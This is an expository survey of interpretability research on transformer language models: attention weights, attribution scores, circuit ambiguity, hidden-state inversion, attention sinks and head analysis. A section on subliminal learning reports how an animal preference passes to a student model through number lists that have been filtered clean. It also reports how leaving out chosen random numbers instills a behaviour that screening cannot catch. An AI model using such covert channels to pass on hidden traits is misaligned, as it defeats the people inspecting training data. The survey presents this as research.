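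The theorem and effective attention don't make the recorded weights uncertain, and those weights matter once a value vector changes. If C's value vector became $(1,1)$ and the weights stayed the same, the head with 0.2 on C would output $(0.6,0.6)$ and the head with 0.8 on C would output $(0.9,0.9)$. Effective attention does not show that difference. The theorem does rule out the claim that only these particular weights could have produced the model's answer.

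The proof also treats the weights as numbers that can be chosen freely, but a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues ignored this step, and finds that the number of alternative sets of weights depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. With the keys fixed, a query of 64 numbers can produce only a small fraction of the possible lists of scores for 1,000 positions. The head may therefore be unable to compute some of the alternative weights, which raises a question for experiments that alter attention weights.

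### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Attribution methods aim to score each part of the input, called a feature, by its contribution to the output. Two popular ones are SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. Both are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

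*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties can prevent attribution scores from showing what would happen if a feature changed a little, which users often want to know. Suppose a model takes a single number as input and outputs 5 at the actual input of 1 and 3 at the baseline of 0. Any method that satisfies completeness must give a score of 2, whether the model's output is rising or falling steeply near 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

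The theorem concerns a user who must choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, using only the feature's score. Whatever rule she uses, her worst-case chance of being right when one hypothesis is true and her worst-case chance when the other is true add up to at most 1, a total she could also reach by tossing a coin. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood she is asking about, and that the set of models she is considering is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

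The worst case over all possible models may not be typical of the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks on each and tested how well attribution methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. The plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, could do better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend changing the input and running the model again.

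The theorem is proved for continuous inputs, but tokens are discrete, so a token cannot be increased slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete inputs with enough possible values. For text, the equivalent question is whether the model's answer would change if a different token were in the same position. Even if this cannot be determined from a token's score, the score may still be part of a correct division of the output under the method's own rules.

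Credit is also hard to divide between words that belong together, as when a model responds to "New York" but not to "New" or "York" alone. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes there are several equally good models that disagree about which feature matters more, so the result is a greater concern for someone who keeps retraining a credit-scoring program than for someone studying one fixed language model.

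### Several circuits for one behaviour

To explain a behaviour by its mechanism, researchers usually look for a circuit and then test it by experiment. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

Méloux and colleagues studied a small network that had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons, and one output. They tested every possible subnetwork by deleting everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations, and found an average of about 536 readings per subnetwork.

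They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with a procedure and looking for neurons that carried its intermediate results. XOR can be computed by many procedures, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They picked two. To test a match, they overwrote the neurons with values from a different input and checked that the output changed as it should under that procedure. Across the two procedures, they found 159 ways of assigning the intermediate results to neurons that passed the test perfectly. These explanations conflict, since they attribute different procedures to the same network or place the same procedure in different neurons.

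A wrong explanation has few chances to fail when there are only four combinations of inputs, and a language model has to handle far more. The experiments offer some support for this more hopeful reading. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But it rose quickly with network size. The median count in the search that began with circuits went from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Language models are both much larger and trained on much more varied material, and nobody can tell from toy networks which effect is stronger.

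The tests may also be too easy. A subnetwork that works on its own isn't necessarily the one the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter standards, including a requirement to justify each omission. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each one predicts and controls the model's behaviour. That might satisfy an engineer, but not someone who wants to know whether a model tested 677 for divisors or looked it up, if both accounts passed every test she had.

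### Recovering the text from the hidden states

Another theorem seems to suggest the opposite. A hidden state is the residual stream vector at one token position after a given layer. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different texts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position, so in principle that one vector identifies the whole text.

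The proof treats the model as a smooth function of its weights. For functions of this type, the distance between the final vectors of two different texts is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of settings, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. It can't be zero for every setting, because Nikolaou and colleagues can construct one that separates the texts, for instance by making a head read almost entirely from the first token where they differ. Training starts from random weights, which have no chance of landing exactly on the line. Each training step can stretch or bend the space of settings but can't squash a whole region of it onto the line.

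The theorem assumes smooth components, random starting weights, a limit on the length of the text, and a finite number of ordinary training steps of limited size. It also assumes that numbers have unlimited precision, whereas computers round them. If GPT-2 stores the last hidden state as 768 numbers of 16 bits each, that vector has at most about $10^{3699}$ possible values. There are about $10^{4814}$ texts of 1,024 tokens, so many of them must share a final vector.

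Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions by comparing about five billion pairs of texts in each of several models, and found none. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and also reports no collisions, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. A small number of texts did collide when activations were rounded to 4 bits.

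Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the text. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state, then does the same for the next position. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Nobody has an efficient way to recover the text from the last position's state alone. The result matters for privacy because a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text.

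The theorem is much less useful to anyone who wants to understand the model. The researcher who asked about 677 already knows her question, and recovering it from the activations would not tell her why the answer was "Yes". The theorem applies equally to an untrained model with random weights, which preserves the input but produces gibberish.

Keeping the whole input can make explanations harder to test. If every layer still contains the full text, a powerful enough decoder can extract anything that follows from the text, including whether 7 divides 677, even if the model never computed this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, for tests in which researchers match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm and then overwrite them. The theorem assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer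 can produce every possible output, that the network solves the task, and that it has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, if researchers may translate the activations in any reversible way, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly.

The theorem proves only that a suitable translation exists. That translation might be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one for Pythia, a family of open language models. In their task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". Their algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. With a flexible enough translation, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly even when the models' weights were random and they could not do the task.

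Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so restricting the test to them makes it informative again, but only if the model stores the relevant information linearly. The algebra gives some reason to expect this, because every attention head reads the residual stream through a matrix. But feed-forward layers are nonlinear and could decode information that no single matrix can extract, so researchers have to check the assumption for each model and each kind of information.

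## Experiments that remove or replace input tokens

The researcher who asked whether 677 is prime can also experiment without looking inside the model. Her prompt is a short list of tokens, so she can save all of it, change one number and run the model again. If she replaces 677 with 687 and the answer changes to "No", the edit caused the change, because nothing else changed. The software picks tokens partly at random, so comparing the probability of "Yes" in the two runs is safer than comparing the answers.

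Researchers can change a number in a prompt and rerun the model with everything else the same, which doctors can't do with a patient's illness. If the output changes, the number mattered, but the experiment doesn't show how the model used it. A long prompt allows more edits than anyone could try, so researchers use attribution methods, which score each token by its estimated influence on the output.

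### Three ways to score a token

The simplest method is deletion, also called occlusion. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as masking or replacing each token in turn and measuring the change in a target score, such as the log-probability of a generated token. A 500-token prompt therefore requires 500 extra runs. The method works without access to the weights as long as the provider reports probabilities.

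Gradient methods need the model's weights, but a single backward pass scores every token. Integrated gradients needs one backward pass for each point on its path from a neutral baseline to the real input. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) use 20 steps, and their baseline is the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text stops.

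Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to text, the method adds the tokens in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when each token is added. Twenty tokens have more than a million subsets, so programs such as SHAP estimate the average from a sample. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) groups SHAP with LIME as surrogate methods, which fit a simpler, interpretable model to the behaviour of the large one.

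These methods can disagree even about two words. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and the score of "Paris" is 12 points higher when both "capital" and "France" are present than when either is missing. Let $c$ be 1 when the model receives the embedding of "capital" and 0 when it receives a neutral placeholder, and let $f$ do the same for "France". One function that fits is

$$S = 12\,c^2 f$$

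Deleting either word lowers the score by 12, so deletion assigns 12 to each. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can be added. In each order, the score rises by the full 12 points when the second word is added, so each word averages 6. Integrated gradients moves $c$ and $f$ together from 0 to 1. When both equal $t$, the sensitivity to $c$ is $24t^2$ and the sensitivity to $f$ is $12t^2$. Integrating these along the path gives 8 for $c$ and 4 for $f$.

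| Method | "capital" | "France" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Shapley values | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 4 | 12 |

All three calculations are correct. Deletion measures the effect of removing one word, and its scores add up to twice the total effect because it credits each word with all of it. Shapley values split the effect equally. The 8 and 4 from integrated gradients depend on how the model responds to vectors partway between a placeholder and a word, which no prompt contains. If the model computed $12\,c f^2$ instead, it would give the same outputs for all four possible prompts, but the two scores would swap.

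If a prompt mentioned France twice and either mention were enough to produce the same output, deleting either one alone would change nothing, so both would score zero. Someone who read the scores as shares of the credit would wrongly conclude that the country was irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove related impossibility results about what such scores can predict.

### Testing the scores

Most tests of attribution scores also remove tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes two. The first replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, which should greatly lower the probability of the correct next token if the scores are faithful. The second does the same to all the other tokens, and the probability should fall only slightly.

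A film review reduced to five scattered words is unlike anything in the model's training data, and a vector of zeros isn't the embedding of any token. When the probability of the model's prediction drops, the cause may therefore be the lost evidence or the damaged input. ReAGent, another attribution method, replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a smaller language model. This produces more natural text, but replacing "France" with "Italy" measures the difference between naming those two countries, rather than the effect of naming a country at all.

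A gentler test keeps each token at random, with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favors methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, gradient methods about 20, and the value zeroing method only 8. The words kept by random scores preserved the model's prediction better than those kept by any of the six established methods in the comparison.

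Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens to keep. The tokens stay in the same order of importance, but every method now keeps the same amount of text on average. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 5% to 95%. They used two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Three of the datasets ask for a classification (two of film reviews and one of yes/no questions about a passage), and two ask for longer answers (questions about stories, and biographies to continue).

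With this correction, every method beat random scores on average at choosing words to keep, but several failed to beat them at choosing words whose removal would change the output. These were raw attention, value zeroing and ReAGent on one model and three gradient methods on the other, so the result doesn't identify which methods to avoid. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above one half. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order, and either possibility should worry a user who wants to see the five words that mattered.

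Huang and Chan also introduce their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with information from attention. It had the best average on the removal test for both models and for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but no method was clearly best on the test of words to keep. The comparison was not entirely even, because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset based on how well it did on the same kind of test.

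In one negative film review, Grad-ELLM highlights the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tend to highlight "positive" alone. The longer highlight is more plausible to a reader, because "positive" by itself suggests a favorable review. Only experiments on the model can show whether it is also more faithful.

Deletion tests are also hard to interpret when a model can give the answer without the deleted text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports tests on biographies that used only prompts and replies, without access to the model's weights. Removing the sentences identified as important had a limited effect, regardless of the method used to identify them, because models can write plausible text from memory. If a researcher deletes the sentence giving Marie Curie's birthplace from a prompt and the model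 still writes "Warsaw", the researcher can't tell whether the model used that sentence when it was there.

### Following influence through generated text

Everything so far concerns a single output token or a short answer. In a longer answer, each new token depends on both the prompt and what the model has already written. Walker and Ewetz point out that the usual methods score the prompt's direct effect on the chosen output tokens and ignore the generated text in between. If the model writes "She has 12 apples" and then uses it to reach its answer, the prompt sentence that the 12 came from may get a score near zero.

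The CAGE method builds a graph with an arrow from each earlier piece of text to each later piece that it influenced. Any attribution method can supply the strengths of the arrows. CAGE sets negative strengths to zero and scales the strengths of the arrows into each generated piece so that they sum to 1. It then multiplies the strengths along every path from the prompt to the output and adds the products.

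Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one intermediate sentence before its answer. The intermediate sentence gets 0.9 of its influence from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. The answer gets 0.7 from the intermediate sentence, 0.1 directly from the first prompt sentence and 0.2 directly from the second. Direct scores make the second prompt sentence look twice as important as the first. CAGE also counts the influence that passes through the intermediate sentence, so the first prompt sentence scores $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73$ and the second scores $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27$.

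Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. One dataset consists of multi-step arithmetic problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted as distractors. For each problem, they measured the fraction of original sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this fraction in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With sentence deletion on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, it rose from 0.19 to 0.44. The highest value in any comparison was 0.64, so more than a third of the original sentences still fell outside that range.

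The measure also assumes that the model should use every original sentence about equally, which is a person's idea of how to solve the problem. The deletion tests are better evidence about the model. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, in order of their scores, and recorded how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons reported for two other tasks, by 11% on average. In those tasks, the 8-billion-weight models had to repeat facts from a list or combine several facts to answer a question.

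Such consistent results are good evidence that ignoring the generated text loses something. They don't show that the graph describes the computation, and Walker and Ewetz don't claim that it does. Influence in a transformer doesn't simply multiply along paths, and setting negative strengths to zero hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. End-of-sequence tokens are also strange input in the middle of a prompt. Intermediate text matters most for models that write out their reasoning before answering.

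### Text that means something different to the model

In these experiments, researchers treat the prompt as words, but the model receives token numbers, so an edit that looks small may change the input more than it appears to. In GPT-2, for example, changing 677 to 127 also reduces the number of tokens from two to one, so a different answer could come from the new value or the new token count.

Language models have more trouble with the letters inside a token. In a 2024 lecture on tokenizers, Andrej Karpathy asked GPT-4 how many times the letter "l" occurs in ".DefaultCellStyle", a name from computer code that its tokenizer treats as one token. It answered three, but there are four. The spelling isn't in the input, so the model must learn it from other text. GPT-4 also failed to reverse the name until Karpathy had it first write out the characters with spaces between them, which gave each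 character its own token.

Models can respond strangely to tokens they rarely saw in training. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported on LessWrong in 2023 that when they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, it replied "distribute". The name was probably common in the text used to build the tokenizer but almost absent from the text used to train the model. This would have left its embedding close to its random starting value, which a reader could not tell by looking at the word.

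Conversely, text that looks like nonsense can work as an ordinary prompt. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) had the model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each of 100 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, a search program then swapped tokens one after another to look for another prompt that would make those responses as likely as possible. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", it found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

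To compare prompts, Melamed and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average difference between a response's log-probability under the original prompt $p^*$ and under the new prompt $p$:

$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\right]$$

The score is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability. The garbled soil prompt scored 3.7. GPT-4 read the responses and suggested the prompt "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which scored 19.4. If the scores use natural logarithms, a typical response is about 40 times less likely under the garbled prompt than under the original, and about 270 million times less likely under GPT-4's suggestion.

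This comparison is only partly between nonsense and good English. GPT-4 had to guess the instruction from the responses and missed the request for two ways. The garbled prompt keeps "aerate soil" and most of "ways", so a person could guess its subject. But the odd pieces seem to matter too, because randomly replacing tokens harmed garbled prompts more than the originals. When Melamed and colleagues made the search favour fluent or common English, the match did not improve.

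Many of the prompts also worked on models that weren't used in the search. GPT-4, as the judge, gave the top mark to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and 62 from GPT-4 itself, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. But similar outputs don't imply similar computations. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), a follow-up study, cites earlier work in which machine-made prompts often produced different activation paths in a model than comparable natural text did.

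Readers can also misjudge how a model uses an ordinary prompt. Melamed and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave a model several worked examples, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance barely fell, although a reader would naturally assume that the model was learning from the labels.

### Traits in lists of numbers

People can read training data and still be unable to tell what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues reproduced it on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining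 replies, without the instruction about the animal. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling setting, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition can be. The effect also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned a wolf. The untrained model mentioned one 8.9% of the time.

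| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | none | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The effect was weak or absent with the wrong rank or a different system prompt, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They also switched the learned addition on and off at individual tokens. For cats and eagles, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, while switching it on at every other token produced very little.

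Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon fragile. It does depend on specific conditions, but it can be very strong when they are met. Their evidence is also limited to open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect more consistently in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The teacher's instruction acts largely like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and a student trained on the teacher's outputs learns the same vector. This study also finds subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

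The effect can occur without a teacher. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, describes training models to predict random numbers. Long and Paulo estimated which numbers would push a model towards or away from naming a particular animal. Leaving selected numbers out of the training signal changed which animal the models named. This worked best on models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model that began from different random weights, so an inspector couldn't screen training data with a fixed list of suspicious numbers.

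### Whether highlighted words help people predict a model

Even faithful scores are useful only if people can do something with them. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations helped students with some background in computing or statistics predict a classifier's output. In one test, the students studied the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its output on new cases. In a second, they saw one case and predicted how the output would change after an edit. LIME's scores helped with tables of personal data but had no clear benefit on film reviews, where LIME highlights words. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

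In 2021, Siddhant Arora and colleagues gave people a more active task: editing hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident about whether they were genuine or fake. When the classifier was a simple linear model, seeing its word weights helped participants. When it was BERT, they did no better with highlights from popular attribution methods than with no explanation. They did do better when they saw the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT, perhaps because those weights apply to every review, while highlights describe one review at a time. Both studies used classifiers with only two possible answers, which are much easier to predict than the text of a chatbot's reply.

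## Observing attention maps across many texts

Experiments on input tokens don't show which parts of the model use a word. Attention maps give a first indication, but each map covers only one text, so a striking pattern may be a coincidence. Researchers therefore collect maps from many texts and look for attention heads that repeatedly show the same pattern.

### Heads that follow grammar

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 of BERT's attention heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Some heads attended by position. On average, four put more than half of their attention weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token.

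To look for grammar, they used newspaper sentences with the grammatical relations already marked. For each head, they counted how often the word that received the most weight matched the marked relation. They compared this with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun ("the" to "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
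| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb ("was" to "eaten") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

BERT learned these relations from ordinary text, mainly by filling in missing words, without being explicitly taught them. Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores a little, but that can hardly explain gaps of more than 40 points. For nouns that modify other nouns, however, the best head did no better than always picking the next word, and no single head was good at grammar in general. Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the maps from all the heads, along with some information about the words. It found the right word 77% of the time, well above its score with maps from a version of BERT whose weights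 were mostly random. BERT's maps therefore contain a lot of information about grammar, spread over many heads.

Another head linked mentions of a person or thing to earlier mentions of the same one, and was right 65% of the time. A program that looked for a matching main word was right 52% of the time, and one that used a few hand-written rules was right 69% of the time.

### Attention sinks

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all the attention went to the separator, a token that marks where a passage ends. The separator occurs twice in a text of about 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given it less than 2%. The heaviest weights in BERT's maps mostly had nothing to do with grammar. Anyone who took the weights as a measure of importance would conclude that BERT relied mostly on the markers between passages.

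Clark and colleagues thought that a head probably puts its weight on the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly put their weight on the separator. They also calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes to the weights on the separator would make very little difference to BERT's output. This fits the finding by Brunner and colleagues that the separator's peak disappears from effective attention. Clark and colleagues thought it less likely that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use. If it did, heads should read widely from the passage when they update the separator, but over 90% of that weight went to the separators themselves.

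Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. In models that write text, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the first token, on average. In Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the share was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. The largest model has 16,128 heads, so more than 12,000 of its maps consist mainly of one bright column.

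The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head can't be switched off, but it can have almost no effect by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on a name whose value vector has length 3. The first token then adds a vector of length 0.09 to the sum, while the name adds one of length 0.3, more than three times as long, even though the name is barely visible on the map.

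Barbero and colleagues show a head of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B. It puts its attention weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the first token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest.

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that a standard model can't avoid a sink on one artificial task. Each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the first, and at every other position it must output zero. If a head put much weight on ordinary tokens at those other positions, their value vectors would have to be almost zero. But the same value vectors have to carry the tokens' content when the trigger arrives. The head therefore puts nearly all its weight at those positions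 on the first token, which has no content in this task. Ran-Milo also showed that attention whose weights need not sum to 1 can solve the task without a sink. The theorem is strongest for models with one layer. For deeper models, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

Evidence from full language models supports the same conclusion. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights and added a gate to some of them, a small component that can turn a head's output down depending on the current residual stream. When each head had its own gate, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to about 6%, and the models predicted text equally well. Gates that depended only on the token or its position left most of the sinks in place. The sink therefore seems to be a way of turning down a head's output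 that the model no longer needs when a gate can do it.

It is less clear what the models gain from switching so many heads off. Barbero and colleagues think sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the model if they had removed the start marker. They expected training on longer texts to produce more sinks, and found this in small models, which had almost none when trained on texts of 128 tokens. But Sun and colleagues found about as many sinks in models trained with a maximum length of 256 tokens as with 4,096. When they trained models only on predictions that came after at least 1,024 tokens of text, the share of heads with sinks dropped to between 1% and 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads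 ignore distant text when the nearby words are enough. The two sets of models differed greatly in size, so the results may not contradict each other directly, but over-mixing alone doesn't explain why training only on long contexts should remove the sinks.

### Where a sink comes from

The word at the first position hardly affects how much attention that position receives. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 texts of 40 tokens each: film reviews, maths problems and computer code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text put 56% of their attention weight on the first position. When the researchers set the first token's embedding to zero, 99.7% of this attention remained. When they replaced the position vector at the first position with the one for the second, only 3% remained.

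GPT-2's first feed-forward layer converts the original position vector into a signal with a few very large values, and the later heads respond to this signal rather than to the original vector. Every later head adds a fixed vector to its queries that matches the signal. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the converted signals of the first two positions after the first layer, the attention on the first position fell to 6% of its usual level. Swapping the original position vectors at the same point changed almost nothing. Many other models have attention sinks without all of these parts, so they must produce sinks in some other way.

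*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the attention sink in Llama-2-7B appears around layer 2, just as the first token's residual stream vector becomes much longer. In some models, ordinary tokens also become sinks partway through the layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens that behave normally up to layer 22 and attract heavy attention after that, though a reader could not identify them from the text alone.

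Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, looked for signs of a sink before it shows up in the maps. They compared different prompts at the same layer of the same model and found that the residual stream had often begun to change two or three layers before the sink appeared, though how well this predicted a sink varied between groups of prompts. They then edited the residual stream just after a layer had finished computing its attention. That layer's maps stayed the same, but sinks in later layers weakened in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened in GPT-OSS. In Qwen2.5, the effect on the next layer was small, about two percentage points of attention, but random edits of the same size did not have the same effect.

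### Sorting maps by their shape

Nobody can look through thousands of maps for every text, so Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated the maps as pictures. Using StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, they collected 72 million maps from pieces of Java code, each 256 tokens long. They hid half of each map and trained an image network to fill in the missing half. The network could learn this only after they put the weights on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise a few very large weights dominated the rest. A second program then grouped the maps that the network represented similarly.

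Some of the groups had familiar shapes, such as diagonal lines and vertical stripes. Others contained nested squares, which Katzy and colleagues believe nobody had described before. The squares did not appear when the models were given random tokens, so the researchers suggest they may be a sign of meaningful computation. The squares could also just reflect the layout of Java code, which random tokens lack.

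Katzy and colleagues also tested whether the shapes can be used to detect when a model is wrong. For each prediction, they gave a classifier the group that each head's map belonged to. Half of the predictions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between 55% and 70%, depending on the kind of code the model was completing, so the shapes carry some information about errors, but usually not much.

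Finally, they switched off the heads that had mattered most to the classifier. In the best case, this gave a net gain of 271 correct answers out of 2,000. But they had chosen the 2,000 cases so that the model got half of them right, and a model that was usually right would have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose. Switching off too many heads made every correct answer wrong. Puzzlingly, accuracy rose at first whether they removed heads whose patterns went with wrong answers or with right ones. A head's association with correct answers evidently doesn't show that the model needs it. Katzy and colleagues present their method as an efficient way to choose heads for closer study, and say it finds patterns rather than explanations.

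### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Studying even one head closely can take a lot of work. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and used on four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool collects the texts where a head's attention weights are largest. It can also show which features the head copies and split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, using an expansion that Kamath and colleagues introduced earlier.

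The first was an induction head, a type that finds an earlier match for the current text and attends to what followed it. This one matched sounds. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest pair of features linked an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, making another one more likely as the next token. The attention map suggested that the head was involved in rhyme, and the features explained both the match and what the head did with it.

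Researchers already knew the second head from a study of how the model tracks line width, in which the head attends from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text it also joins the pieces of long words and of years. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" back to "interpret". In 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", it attends from the second piece to the first. The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into three separate clusters, one for each job, so these are probably three behaviours rather than one.

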